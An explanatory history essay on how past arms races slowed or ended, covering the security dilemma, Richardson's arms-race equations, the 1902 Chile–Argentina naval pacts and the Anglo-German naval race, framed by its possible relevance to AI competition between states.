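# How past arms races de-escalated, and which of their causes could apply to AI

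## What an arms race is, why it escalates, and what counts as its end

An arms race is a competition in which two or more states build up weapons at an unusual rate, each largely in response to the others. Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson (2016), in *Arms Races in International Politics*, date both the term and the phenomenon to the nineteenth century, when steam engines, steel hulls and fast-changing guns made states newly eager to keep pace with potential enemies. The best-known examples are the battleship race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union after the Second. Several races ended in war, but others slowed or stopped while the rivals were at peace. Those peaceful cases are newly relevant because many people now describe the competition over advanced artificial intelligence, especially between the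 United States and China, as an arms race.

The standard definition comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, whose *Arms Races* (1958) defines an arms race as a competitive peacetime increase in arms by two states or coalitions, arising from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". Huntington therefore excluded the expansion of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s, which took place without apparent reference to any other fleet. Routine replacement of old equipment doesn't count either, although Mahnken and colleagues concede that nobody can say exactly where upkeep becomes racing. Because the boundary is vague, counts differ. The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (1951), counted only three great arms races in history, while Huntington listed thirteen since 1840, so any claim about how arms races usually end depends on which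 list one uses.

A strategic rivalry is a lasting relationship in which two states see each other as threatening competitors, and an arms race may be one phase of it. Britain and France were competitors for most of the period from the mid-eighteenth century to the late nineteenth, but they raced for only part of it. By Huntington's account, France kept a navy roughly two-thirds as strong as Britain's until the 1840s, and both governments tolerated this. They raced from about 1841 to 1865, returned to the old ratio for some twenty years, and began racing again in 1884.

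### Fear, gain and the trouble of telling them apart

In a security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes another less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), contrasts this with putting bars on the windows of a house, which protects the householder from burglars without threatening anyone else. States seldom have protection of that kind available. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea could bring British troops closer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was only half right, because the Germans knew that in any quarrel their colonies and trade would be vulnerable to the Royal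 Navy.

States can get into an arms race without acting foolishly. No higher authority enforces their promises, and a peaceful government cannot bind its successors, so a state has reason for some caution even toward a rival with good intentions today. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) therefore treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of arms competition between states with compatible goals.

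In a spiral, each side keeps arming because it misreads the other's defensive steps as hostile. Jervis traced this to two linked failures of empathy. Leaders do not see that their own weapons frighten others, so they conclude that a rival who arms in reply must be planning an attack. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, assured a Senate committee that the treaty founding NATO was aimed only at armed aggression. He added that any nation that thought itself the target should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to NATO was evidence of Soviet guilt. Leaders who think this way also believe that extra weapons cost only money, so when in doubt they buy more.

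Jervis contrasted this "spiral model" with a "deterrence model", and MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares the two. In the spiral model, one state applies pressure to make another behave better, but the other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first state decides that it was too mild and presses harder, until two countries with minor differences are close to war. The remedy is reassurance. In the deterrence model, the remedy is firmness, because the rival wants gains, takes a concession as a sign of weakness and asks for more. When the conceding state finally refuses to concede more, the rival does not believe it, goes too far and sets off a war.

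So each remedy is harmful in the other situation. Conciliation may end a race with a frightened state but feed one with an ambitious state. British leaders in the 1930s had learned from the First World War to look for legitimate grievances behind a rival's hostility, and they applied that lesson to Hitler. Jervis judged their policy well designed for a Germany that accepted the existing order, but he thought it helped destroy Europe because the actual Germany did not.

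A government would therefore like to know which kind of rival it faces. The MIT notes suggest asking whether the rival's real aims go beyond its stated ones, whether its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether getting what it demands would make it better able to take more. A government in the middle of a race can rarely answer these questions. Some aggressors do not see themselves as aggressors (the notes mention Kaiser Wilhelm II's Germany), and conciliation may be safer with them.

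A rival's behaviour does not show whether it is acting from fear or for gain. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) points out that the same hostile act can come from either motive, and that if behaviour gave the answer, governments would presumably notice when they were in a security dilemma and do something about it. Western leaders took North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 as proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand. Later archival work indicates that he approved the attack only because he was convinced the Americans would not resist. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is even harder to classify, because the answer depends on how far back one traces the motives. At first it looks like mutual fear. Later research suggested that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted the missiles partly to put pressure on West Berlin, which looks like gain. But he apparently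 wanted that pressure in order to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which looks like fear again.

Friendly behaviour is just as ambiguous, since a hostile state may make a friendly gesture to lull its rival. Later cases therefore depend on costly signals, which are acts of restraint that would require a hostile state to give up or risk too much. Inspection also helps, at least where each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. Jervis granted that even perfect inspection cannot show what a rival will want in ten years, but it can relieve immediate worries and give warning of a change. Splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones also helps, because each side can see whether the other has kept its part before risking much itself.

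Neither remedy works in what Jervis called a "deep" security dilemma, where both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety but no arrangement can make both of them safe. This happens, for example, when two states each feel secure only with the larger army. Japan in the 1930s may have been another example. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis describes a Japanese government that sought control of Asian raw materials because it expected a war with the West, and he admits that even in retrospect it is hard to see what could have reassured it.

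### Richardson's equations

Richardson, a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to write the process of action and reaction down as mathematics. In the notation of Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, two countries hold arms at levels x and y, and these change over time t as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of each line is the speed at which a country's arms grow. The term ky is the reaction to the rival, which makes the first country build faster the more arms its rival has. The term −ax is the burden of cost, or "fatigue", which grows with the country's own stockpile and slows its build-up. The constant g is grievance, the part of the build-up that would happen even if the rival had no weapons. In the second line, l, b and h are the corresponding constants for the other country. Negative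 grievance stands for goodwill.

Whether the race settles depends on the reaction and cost terms. Suppose the second country adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The first will eventually raise its arms by k/a. The second responds to that increase with l/b times as much, so one full round multiplies the original unit by kl/ab. If ab exceeds kl, each round is smaller than the last and the race settles. Otherwise, if both sides have grievances, the rounds never shrink and both countries' arms grow without limit.

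Two identical rivals, with a = b, k = l and g = h, both settle at x = g/(a − k) if a is larger than k.

| Change | a | k | g | Arms settle at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 0.8 | 2 | 10 |
| Halve the grievance | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 5 |
| Raise the cost term | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 5 |
| Cut the reaction | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

In the starting case, each country at level 5 is still building at a rate of 1. Building stops at level 10, the settled level, and at level 12 stockpiles shrink. A little more suspicion makes a large difference. Raising k from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the settled level to 20, and with k at 1 there is no settled level.

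Once the race is past that threshold, easing the grievance does much less. With a = 1 and k = 1.2, halving g from 2 to 1 slows the growth but does not stop it. Even a settlement that replaces grievance with goodwill, say g = −2, ends the race only if it comes before the stockpiles grow too large. Two countries at level 8 would then begin to disarm, but two at level 12 would keep building, because their reaction to each other's stockpiles outweighs both the goodwill and the cost.

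Richardson called such a treatment a "caricature", and elsewhere said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They leave out planning and bargaining, as well as elections, arms manufacturers and rivalry between an army and a navy. They also have no term for a new weapon that makes the old stockpile worthless, and they don't model the decision to go to war. Richardson did include some strategy in a variant with a term for "submissiveness", reasoning that states arm in peacetime partly to intimidate their enemies and sometimes succeed.

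The equations have also fitted data poorly. Richardson tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew roughly exponentially, as it would in a runaway race. But spending can also grow that way when neither side is reacting to the other, because arms industries at home drive it up or because both sides are responding to a third country. Smith finds only limited evidence that any pair of states has followed stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan came closer than most between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Researchers also have so much freedom in choosing what to measure that a determined one can usually find a version of the equations that fits.

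Some scholars reject the idea that arms races run on action and reaction. Smith cites Dieter Senghaas, who held that states arm mainly for internal reasons and that the rival has little influence. If that is true of a given race, reassuring the rival will achieve little, because the pressure comes from inside each country. The equations are still useful as a checklist of what might change (cost, grievance, reaction), but not as a forecast.

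### Ways to stop, and whether they last

Huntington listed three ways an arms race can end: war, a formal or informal agreement to call it off, or victory for one side when the other gives up. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editors sorted the thirteen races by outcome. Five had ended in war, three had ended through arms control, four had "petered out", and the American–Soviet race was still running. Whether the races helped cause the five wars is a question for statistical research. "Petered out" covers several different kinds of ending, so it is better to classify the peaceful endings by what changed.

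- One side concedes. France took a brief lead over Britain in ironclad warships in the early 1860s, lost it by 1866, and gave up challenging a ratio of three to two that Britain had shown it would pay to keep.
- The money runs out, or other needs press harder. This is a rise in Richardson's cost term. It can restrain a government that is as suspicious as ever.
- The rivals settle the underlying dispute. Downs and Moran, in *Arms Race*, report that the French and Russian naval race against Britain lost its purpose when the ententes of 1904 and 1907 ended the colonial quarrels behind it.
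- The rivals agree limits on weapons. The dispute may survive this untouched. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that governments sign such agreements for disarmament, for stability or for plain advantage, so a signature is weak evidence that the signatories have stopped competing.
- Beliefs about the rival change. Jervis attributed part of the American–Soviet détente of the 1970s to American officials who had come to think that Moscow might really fear an attack. A more frightening third party can also do it: new threats in the mid-1930s removed what was left of the naval rivalry between Britain and the United States.

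Real cases usually mix these, and theory is little help in predicting the mixture. Mahnken and colleagues note that formal models have not explained why some races end in war and others in treaties or tacit deals. Downs adds that races differ in the incentives behind them, so no single strategy will slow them all.

A slowdown may also be only a pause. Britain and France suspended their naval race while they fought as allies in the Crimean War of the 1850s, but by 1858 France had caught up in fast steam battleships, with 29 each. Or the effort may move to other weapons. Germany's race with France on land eased in the mid-1890s, and Germany began building a fleet against Britain. When the naval race eased in 1912, Germany's money and attention went back to the army. The 1987 volume counts that naval race among those that petered out, which is fair if one counts battleships, but Britain and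 Germany were at war two years after it eased.

An arms race reaches a lasting end only when the rivals stop building weapons of any kind against each other and do not start again. They do not have to disarm. Huntington found that from 1865 to 1884, Britain spent between £9.5 million and £10.5 million on its navy in all but two years, and France spent between £6.5 million and £7.5 million. This steady spending resembles Richardson's settled level. The calm lasted nineteen years before the next race began, so it could reasonably be called either an end or a very long pause.

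## Chile and Argentina end a naval race by settling their border, 1887–1902

Chile and Argentina share a border of about 5,300 kilometres, and for much of the nineteenth century they disagreed about where it ran. An 1881 treaty seemed to settle the matter. It gave Argentina Patagonia and Chile control of the Strait of Magellan, and it ran the border along the highest points of the Andes that divide the waters. Two experts would resolve any doubtful stretch (Heinsfeld, *Argentina x Chile*, 2019).

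This wording fixes a line only where the highest peaks are also the watershed. In the south the two diverge, in places by more than 100 kilometres, according to Lacoste's *Chile y Argentina al borde de la guerra (1881-1902)*. Argentina argued for the peaks, which, taken literally, could have given it ports on the Pacific. Chile argued for the watershed, which would have given it mountain valleys with Argentine towns in them. In 1893 the two governments agreed that neither could claim land on the other's ocean, but they still hadn't chosen between peaks and watershed.

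Chile had also beaten its northern neighbours, Peru and Bolivia, in the War of the Pacific (1879–83) and taken their nitrate provinces. It had no final settlement with either, and it feared that Argentina would side with them. A faction in Buenos Aires led by Estanislao Zeballos, a former foreign minister, wanted Argentina to do so. Many Argentines thought Chile would keep expanding. So each government had some reason to suspect that the other wanted more than a favourable border.

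### Ship for ship

In 1887 Chile set aside £3.1 million for a battleship, two cruisers and two torpedo vessels. Argentina ordered two smaller battleships the next year. Chile funded much of its build-up with nitrate exports, and Argentina funded much of its own with grain, cattle and foreign loans.

| Years | Main Chilean orders | Main Argentine orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1887–88 | Battleship *Capitán Prat*, two cruisers | Battleships *Independencia* and *Libertad* |
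| 1890–94 | One cruiser | Three cruisers |
| 1895–96 | Armoured cruisers *Esmeralda* and *O'Higgins*, one smaller cruiser | Armoured cruisers *Garibaldi* and *San Martín* |
| 1897–98 | None | Armoured cruisers *Pueyrredón* and *General Belgrano* |
| 1900–02 | Battleships *Constitución* and *Libertad*, one cruiser | Armoured cruisers *Rivadavia* and *Moreno* |

By 1898, Argentina's Italian-built armoured cruisers had erased Chile's naval lead. Argentine president Julio Roca warned that Argentina would buy two ships for every one Chile bought. Historians disagree about which country ordered first in the last round. Couyoumdjian writes in *Venta de los blindados Constitución y Libertad* (1995) that Argentina ordered *Rivadavia* and *Moreno* in response to the Chilean battleships, whereas Lacoste puts the Argentine order first. The sequence may not matter much, since by then each government was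 buying in expectation of the other's next purchase.

These were very large fleets for small countries. By Lacoste's count, which includes transports and small craft, Chile in 1900 had 33 kilograms of naval shipping per inhabitant, the most in the world, compared with 26 for Britain and 22 for Argentina. Chile's last two battleships cost £2.1 million, or about 14 shillings for each of its three million people. This was more than four times the loan its government had recently managed to raise. The former president Carlos Pellegrini estimated in 1901 that Argentina had spent 100 million pesos on arms.

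Much of the Argentine public wanted a larger navy. Reyes (2026), in *Adalides de la "paz armada" en Sudamérica*, describes a campaign in 1898 that began when a newspaper in Tucumán started collecting donations to buy the navy a ship. Students, public employees, women's committees and immigrant associations joined in. The Argentine minister of war and marine reported that the nation wanted a fleet stronger than the two most powerful South American navies combined, a standard copied from Britain's Royal Navy.

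### Bankers and an unfinished arbitration

Chile and Argentina came close to war in September 1898 but instead sent the disputed southern stretches of their border to Britain for arbitration. The following March, a commission that included the American minister in Buenos Aires settled the border in the Puna de Atacama, a high desert in the north. The British arbitration took years, and the naval race continued in the meantime. Argentine soldiers and police appeared in disputed valleys, Chile protested, and by December 1901 war again looked likely.

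By then Chile, at least, was running out of money. In 1896 it had borrowed in London at a little over 5 per cent, but for its latest loan, of £500,000, it paid 7 per cent. Some German banks offered a larger loan if their adviser in Valparaíso approved. He refused, Couyoumdjian reports, because the government would spend the money on weapons, making war more likely. In April 1902 the Chilean government told Congress that it could not borrow on reasonable terms and asked to pay for the ships out of the reserve set aside for its currency.

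A month earlier the Argentine financier Ernesto Tornquist had asked Barings and Rothschilds, the London bankers of Argentina and Chile respectively, to persuade the Foreign Office to press both governments to cancel their orders. Britain had its own reasons to agree, since British investors had put large sums into the region's railways. Its ministers in Santiago and Buenos Aires found both governments willing in principle, but neither would limit its navy until they had dealt with the underlying quarrels.

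The negotiators also changed. The Chilean foreign minister and the Argentine envoy in Santiago had distrusted each other. Their replacements, José Francisco Vergara Donoso and José Antonio Terry, had taken no part in the dispute.

### The four Pacts of May

On 28 May 1902 Vergara Donoso and Terry signed four documents in Santiago. Supporters of the agreement printed them that year in a pamphlet, *La paz chileno-arjentina*, along with the notes the two men exchanged.

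In the preliminary act, a political declaration, Argentina said it had no wish to expand or to meddle in other countries' affairs. Chile also disclaimed expansion, except for territory it might gain under existing or later treaties. In effect, Argentina would stay out of Chile's dealings with Peru and Bolivia. The ministers made this declaration part of the arbitration treaty.

That treaty required the two countries to submit to arbitration every dispute they could not settle directly, unless it affected either country's constitution. The British government would arbitrate, or the Swiss government if either country broke off relations with Britain. Either country could start a case alone, so neither could block arbitration by refusing to agree on the question to be decided. Neither could appeal a ruling, but the arbitrator could revise one that rested on a forged document or an error of fact.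 The treaty ran for ten years and renewed automatically unless either country gave notice.

The naval convention had these main terms:

- Both countries gave up the warships they had under construction and would make no new purchases for the time being.
- Within a year of ratification they would reduce their existing fleets to a "discreet equivalence" (*discreta* here means something like prudent or reasonable).
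- For five years neither would enlarge its navy without giving the other eighteen months' notice. Coastal fortifications and vessels used only for harbour defence, such as submarines, did not count.
- Neither could sell ships to a country that had an unsettled dispute with the other.

Eighteen months was also the delivery time the British yards had agreed to for Chile's battleships. A government that received notice could therefore order its own ships at once and have them at about the same time as its rival, so there was little to gain from exceeding the agreed limits.

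In the last document, the ministers asked the British arbitrator to appoint a commission to mark the border on the ground. Earlier agreements had failed when Chile and Argentina disagreed about how the wording applied to a particular valley, so the commission would now decide this instead of the two rivals.

The four documents depended on one another. The term "discreet equivalence" set no number, and the ministers agreed in an exchange of notes that the arbitrator would decide if they could not. Chile could hardly accept compulsory arbitration without the political declaration, because Argentina might have used arbitration to bring Peru's claims before a judge. Neither government would cut its fleet while it might still have to fight over the border. In a further exchange, the two governments agreed to help the arbitrator reach his decision before the end of the year.

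### Opposition in the two parliaments

Chile's Senate approved the pacts unanimously. In the Chamber of Deputies, a few opponents held them up for 51 days, at one point with a long speech about hospital autopsies. The chamber then approved the arbitration treaty by 59 votes to 7 and the naval convention by 53 to 13. The Argentine Chamber of Deputies passed the pacts by 62 to 5, over the objections of Zeballos and his allies, who wanted to keep pressure on Chile in the Pacific.

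*La paz chileno-arjentina* also reprints a manifesto by five Chilean opponents of the pacts. They argued that Argentina had evaded every previous treaty and would evade this one, and that the pacts froze Argentina's naval superiority. They also argued that letting the British king rule on the size of the fleet in effect made Chile a British protectorate. They feared that Peru would now demand arbitration over Tacna and Arica, the provinces it still disputed with Chile.

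Some of this was reasonable. In June 1902 the British minister in Santiago sent home a comparison that rated Chile's ships as fewer and worse than Argentina's, though its crews were better. Garay (2012), in *Las carreras armamentistas navales entre Argentina, Chile y Brasil (1891-1923)*, agrees that the limits confirmed Argentine superiority at sea, and argues that Chile received freedom to act in the Pacific in return. The bargain hurt Peru and Bolivia, which had hoped for Argentine help.

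In a clarifying act of 10 July, Vergara Donoso and Terry conceded some of the critics' points. They ruled out arbitration over how Chile carried out its existing treaties. They also agreed that the two countries could disarm ships instead of selling them to make their fleets equivalent, and that each would keep the fleet it needed, Chile in the Pacific and Argentina in the Atlantic.

### Where the ships went

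The convention has no provision for verification, but it hardly needed one for new ships because cheating would have been hard to hide. The four big ships lay in commercial yards at Newcastle, Barrow and Genoa, and neither country had the industry to build replacements at home. A secret order would have required a foreign builder and probably a foreign bank.

In January 1903 the two governments went further and put all four ships in British custody. Britain could release them only with the consent of both. The same accord made "discreet equivalence" specific by requiring Chile to disarm *Capitán Prat* and Argentina to disarm *Garibaldi* and *Pueyrredón*. This part was weaker because each country kept its own disarmed ships. Argentina had no crane that could lift out the turrets, so its ships kept their main guns.

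Selling the ships took most of a year, and neither side was keen to go first. In November 1903 a Chilean newspaper reported that the Argentine navy minister opposed handing over his cruisers until Chile had sold its battleships. Japan, which was about to go to war with Russia, bought the cruisers and renamed them *Kasuga* and *Nisshin*. The British Admiralty had offered £1.5 million for the battleships. After Russia bid £1.76 million, Britain bought them in December through the merchant house Antony Gibbs to keep them from Russia, and renamed them *Swiftsure* and *Triumph*. Chile received £1.8 million for ships contracted at £2.1 million, according to Couyoumdjian's figures, so it lost about 15 per cent of the price by disarming.

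In November 1902, the British arbitrator drew a border between the two claims, adopting neither the peaks nor the watershed. Both countries accepted it, and the commission began setting up the boundary markers.

### Brazil reopens the competition

The naval limits lasted roughly their five-year term. In 1904 Brazil, which had fallen behind both neighbours, adopted a large building programme. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made older ones obsolete, and Brazil then changed its plans and ordered three of the new type. Zeballos, by then foreign minister again, pressed for Argentina to respond. Garay dates Argentina's formal withdrawal from the limits with Chile to 1908, but according to other accounts the two governments agreed to cancel the last few months.

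Argentina ordered two dreadnoughts in 1910 and named them after the cruisers it had sold to Japan. Each displaced about 27,500 tons, more than three times as much as the cruiser it was named after. Chile also ordered two, but the First World War delayed the delivery of one, and Chile never received the other. In 1911 Argentina and Brazil informally agreed that neither would acquire a third battleship.

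So the pacts ended the race between Chile and Argentina for about eight years, but they did not end naval competition in South America. When Argentina rearmed, it did so against Brazil. Chile and Argentina have stayed at peace for more than a century since the naval limits expired, although a dispute over islands in the Beagle Channel brought them close to war in 1978.

### Arbitration, exhaustion or prestige

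Lacoste credits arbitration, which he thinks prevailed because Argentine leaders such as the former president Bartolomé Mitre joined forces with British capital against the war party. The main rival explanation is financial exhaustion. President Roca and the American minister in Buenos Aires both attributed the end of the race to the two countries' poor credit, and the timing fits, since Chile had failed to borrow a few weeks before the pacts. But a shortage of money doesn't always end a race, even when it makes a government want a deal. Chile had also failed to raise a loan in London or Berlin in 1898, and it went on buying ships. In 1914, when nitrate revenue was falling and Chile could not place the loan for its second dreadnought, its government sounded out Brazil about a limit of one dreadnought per country, but by October it had received no answer.

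Prestige is a weaker explanation for the end of the race in 1902. Garay argues that South American governments bought battleships to raise their international standing, and stopped in the 1920s because the First World War and the worldwide disarmament movement had changed how they valued such ships. This is plausible for the 1920s, but big ships had not lost their appeal in 1902, as the dreadnought orders soon showed.

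Most likely, a lack of credit brought both governments to negotiate, and the political settlement made it safe for them to end the race. Both had insisted on a political settlement first, and the peace held after they could afford battleships again. Settling the Pacific question along with the border helped, because a border agreement alone would not have reassured Chile while it still expected Argentina to join its enemies in the north. Chile and Argentina also had help from Britain, which decided the border, held the ships and eventually bought two of them. One case cannot show that border settlements generally end arms races, and testing that would take statistical work.

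## Britain and Germany fail to agree, and their naval race slackens anyway, 1898–1914

Chile and Argentina had agreed to deal with their border first and their fleets second. Britain and Germany could not agree on the order. Germany wanted a political agreement before it would limit its navy, while Britain wanted the naval limit first. They reached neither agreement, but their naval race had slackened by 1913, a year before they went to war. The main reasons were that Germany had fallen behind and needed the money for its army.

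### Tirpitz's fleet

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran Germany's Imperial Naval Office, designed a fleet to win concessions from Britain without fighting. His navy law of 1898 provided for 19 battleships. A second law, in 1900, raised the number to 38 and gave the navy seventeen years to build them. Tirpitz wanted two capital ships (battleships and, later, battlecruisers) for every three of Britain's. In the North Sea, near its own bases, a fleet of that size would have a fair chance of defending itself. Even if it lost, it might sink so many British ships that victory would not be worth having. Tirpitz called this the "risk theory" and expected Britain to avoid the risk by accepting Germany as an equal world power and making room for it overseas. Historian Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) describes the fleet as both a deterrent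 and a lever.

*Strategy and Arms Races* (Echevarria 2015) examines three assumptions behind the plan. Tirpitz assumed that German industry could keep up with British shipyards, which was reasonable for an economy that doubled in size between 1889 and 1913. He also assumed that Britain would not ally with another naval power, but it allied with Japan in 1902 and reached an agreement with Russia in 1907, so it could bring ships home from distant seas. His third assumption, that the German army would not need the money, failed later.

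The plan also conflicted with British policy. Since 1889 Britain had aimed to keep a navy equal to the next two largest combined. *Anglo-German Relations Prior to the Great War*, a thesis on the 1912 negotiations, argues that this "two-power standard" and the risk theory could not both succeed. Germany would not feel safe without a fleet that could cripple the Royal Navy, and any such fleet would make Britain feel unsafe.

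### Eight ships against four

Britain was slow to treat Germany as its main naval rival. According to Bönker, the Admiralty worried more about France and Russia until well after 1906. But Japan had destroyed much of the Russian fleet in 1904–05, and the ententes of 1904 and 1907 reconciled Britain with both countries, which left Germany as the main rival.

HMS *Dreadnought* had meanwhile given Germany a chance to catch up, because it made all older capital ships obsolete, including some fifty British ones. Germany's navy law of 1906 paid for three large ships of the new type a year, and the law of 1908 raised the rate to four a year for the next four years. In *England and the German Fleet* (1920), an extract from his memoirs, Tirpitz insists that the 1908 law added no ships to the planned total and only shortened the service life of existing ones. This is accurate, but a dreadnought replaced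 every old battleship that retired early, and the British judged the German fleet by its number of dreadnoughts.

In early 1909 many people in Britain suspected that German yards were secretly building even faster than German naval law provided. Many Germans feared that the Royal Navy would attack before the German fleet grew too strong. After a public outcry, Britain ordered eight capital ships that year to Germany's four.

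Both governments then had to find the money. In Britain, the Liberals' People's Budget of 1909 raised taxes to pay for warships and social reforms. It caused a constitutional crisis but passed the following year. Germany's central government got most of its revenue from tariffs, indirect taxes and contributions from its member states. Its naval budget had risen from 259 million marks in 1906 to 419 million in 1909. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow tried to introduce an inheritance tax, but wealthy landowners defeated it, and he left office that summer.

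By then Bülow had begun to doubt the whole plan. He thought Germany could not afford both a strong army and a strong navy for long, and he pressed Tirpitz on whether the fleet could survive a British attack. Tirpitz conceded that it still had no real chance. Bülow's successor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also wanted a deal with Britain, but Tirpitz had the Kaiser's support. Between 1908 and 1912 Britain launched 29 capital ships and Germany 17, according to Maurer (2014), an article on Winston Churchill's arms-control proposals. Germany fell further behind even though its naval budget nearly doubled in those years, while Britain's rose by a little over 40 per cent.

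### Haldane goes to Berlin

In July 1911 Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir, in Morocco, to pressure France. Britain publicly backed France, and many Germans saw the outcome as a humiliation. Tirpitz told Bethmann that Germany had suffered a diplomatic defeat and should respond with another navy law. Bethmann feared this would lead to war with Britain.

Two businessmen arranged talks between the governments. Albert Ballin, director of the Hamburg-America shipping line, was close to the Kaiser. Sir Ernest Cassel, a London banker, was a friend of Churchill, who had recently become First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister for the navy. In late January 1912 Cassel took a short memorandum to Berlin in which British ministers asked Germany to accept British superiority at sea and not to enlarge its naval programme, and if possible to reduce it. In return, Britain would not obstruct German colonial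 expansion, and each country would promise not to join others in aggression against the other. Cassel returned with a friendly letter from the Kaiser and an outline of Germany's new navy bill.

Because the two sides used go-betweens, it was unclear which had approached the other. Richard Haldane, the British war minister, first heard of the exchange as a message from the Kaiser. The Kaiser thought the British had approached him because they feared his fleet, according to *Doomed to failure* (2014), a chapter of the biography *Kaiser Wilhelm II*. Bethmann had told him in January that an agreement could bring Germany a large colonial empire in Africa and split Britain from France and Russia. By 7 February the Kaiser already saw himself as "leader of the United States of Europe". Tirpitz suspected a British trick to stop his bill.

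Haldane arrived on 8 February with instructions to explore an agreement but not to conclude one. He told Bethmann that Britain had no secret military treaties, but that Germany must not count on British neutrality if it attacked France. He also warned that Britain would lay down two ships for each one Germany added to its programme.

The next day Haldane spent nearly three hours with the Kaiser and Tirpitz. Tirpitz wanted Britain to limit its own building and called the two-power standard hard on Germany. They soon saw that they would never agree on a ratio, so they looked for a way to avoid the subject. The two countries would sign a political agreement that did not mention ships, and the Kaiser would then announce that, because relations had improved, he was delaying the new ships and spreading them over a longer period. The Kaiser also gave Haldane a confidential copy of the bill, which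 was long and technical. Haldane put it in his pocket without reading it.

On 10 February Haldane and Bethmann worked on the political agreement. They also discussed colonies in Africa and the Baghdad Railway, a German project that worried Britain because it would run toward the Persian Gulf. These talks went well. The question of neutrality did not, and over the next month the two governments exchanged several formulas:

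- Bethmann's first draft would have had each country observe "benevolent neutrality" if the other became entangled in a war, subject to existing treaties. Haldane objected that Britain could not then help France if Germany tried to seize the Channel ports.
- Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, offered a promise that Britain would make no unprovoked attack on Germany and would not join any combination that intended one.
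- The German government asked him to add that Britain would stay neutral "should war be forced upon Germany". The British cabinet refused.

Meanwhile Admiralty staff had read the bill. British ministers already knew about the extra battleships, but the larger surprise was how many ships Germany meant to keep ready for action. Every winter, recruits filled the active German fleet and made it less fit to fight, which gave Britain some relief. The bill would create a third active squadron, raising the number of battleships ready for action from 17 to 25, and would add 15,000 officers and men by 1920. Tirpitz considered this a cheap way to improve efficiency. The Admiralty saw a fleet that could strike at any time of year, and Langhorne (1971), in *The Naval Question in Anglo-German Relations, 1912–1914*, describes the Admiralty's shock as genuine.

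On 18 March Bethmann rejected the last British formula as "worthless to our purpose". Germany went ahead with the bill.

### Why neither minimum was acceptable

Bethmann had some reason to call the formula worthless. A British promise not to attack without provocation still left Britain free to join France and Russia in a continental war, which was the war German planners feared most. But the British could hardly give more. A promise of neutrality might have ended their understanding with France, and Germany was offering only to modify the navy bill in return, so Britain would still have had to outbuild the German fleet.

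Historians disagree about how much Bethmann asked for. Langhorne holds that Germany would settle only for unconditional neutrality, which no British cabinet could grant. *Anglo-german Relations Prior to the Great War* argues instead that Bethmann dropped this demand and accepted a formula that depended on who the aggressor was, and that Germany was therefore more reasonable, and Britain less so, than most accounts allow. The German wording supports this argument, since it applied only to a war "forced upon" Germany. But it left open who would decide whether a war had been forced. If Austria-Hungary quarrelled with Russia and Germany came in to help its ally, Germany could claim that Russia had forced it to fight, as it did in August 1914.

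Tirpitz was the other obstacle. Bethmann and most German diplomats wanted a deal, but Tirpitz refused to give up the naval bill, and they could not overrule him because the Kaiser consistently took his side. Haldane noticed this in Berlin and warned his colleagues that Bethmann might not prevail.

The talks did achieve one small cut. Tirpitz gave up one of the three extra ships in the bill, and Churchill then dropped two he had planned in response. The table shows the six-year building programmes Churchill had worked out for each case.

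| German programme | German ships | British yearly programme | British ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | 12 | 4, 3, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 21 |
| New bill as drafted | 15 | 5, 4, 5, 4, 5, 4 | 27 |
| New bill with one ship dropped | 14 | 4, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 25 |

### Sixteen to ten

On the day Bethmann rejected the formula, Churchill explained his policy to the House of Commons. Britain would build 16 dreadnoughts for every 10 German ones as long as Germany kept to its existing law, and two for each ship that Germany added.

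Under the second part of the rule, building extra ships would have left Germany weaker relative to Britain. Suppose Germany had 20 dreadnoughts and Britain 32, which is the 16:10 ratio. If Germany added four and Britain answered with eight, Germany would have 24 to Britain's 40, and would have dropped from 62.5 to 60 per cent of British strength. Churchill told a newspaper editor that the policy would "break these fellows' hearts in peace or their necks in war". Britain's threat to build two for one was credible because it could build faster and had shown in 1909 that it could raise the money.

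In the same speech, Churchill proposed what he called a naval holiday. If Germany built none of the three ships it was expected to start in 1913, Britain would cancel the five it would otherwise build. Neither government would have to sign anything. He proposed a holiday twice more in 1913. In the final version, Britain would skip four ships and Germany two, saving Britain £12 million and Germany £6 million over three years.

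The Kaiser answered privately that such arrangements were possible only between allies. In February 1914 Tirpitz told a committee of the Reichstag, the German parliament, that he had received no official offer and that Germany would reject one if it came. German leaders refused because a pause would preserve British superiority, might put shipyard workers out of work, and would reopen the navy law, which fixed the fleet's size and building schedule. A British naval attaché in Berlin reported that going back on this law was almost constitutionally impossible. Tirpitz feared above all that the offer might appeal to the Reichstag, where the Social Democrats, who opposed naval increases, had become the largest party in January 1912. In 1913 he complained that the mood there was no longer so hostile to a holiday.

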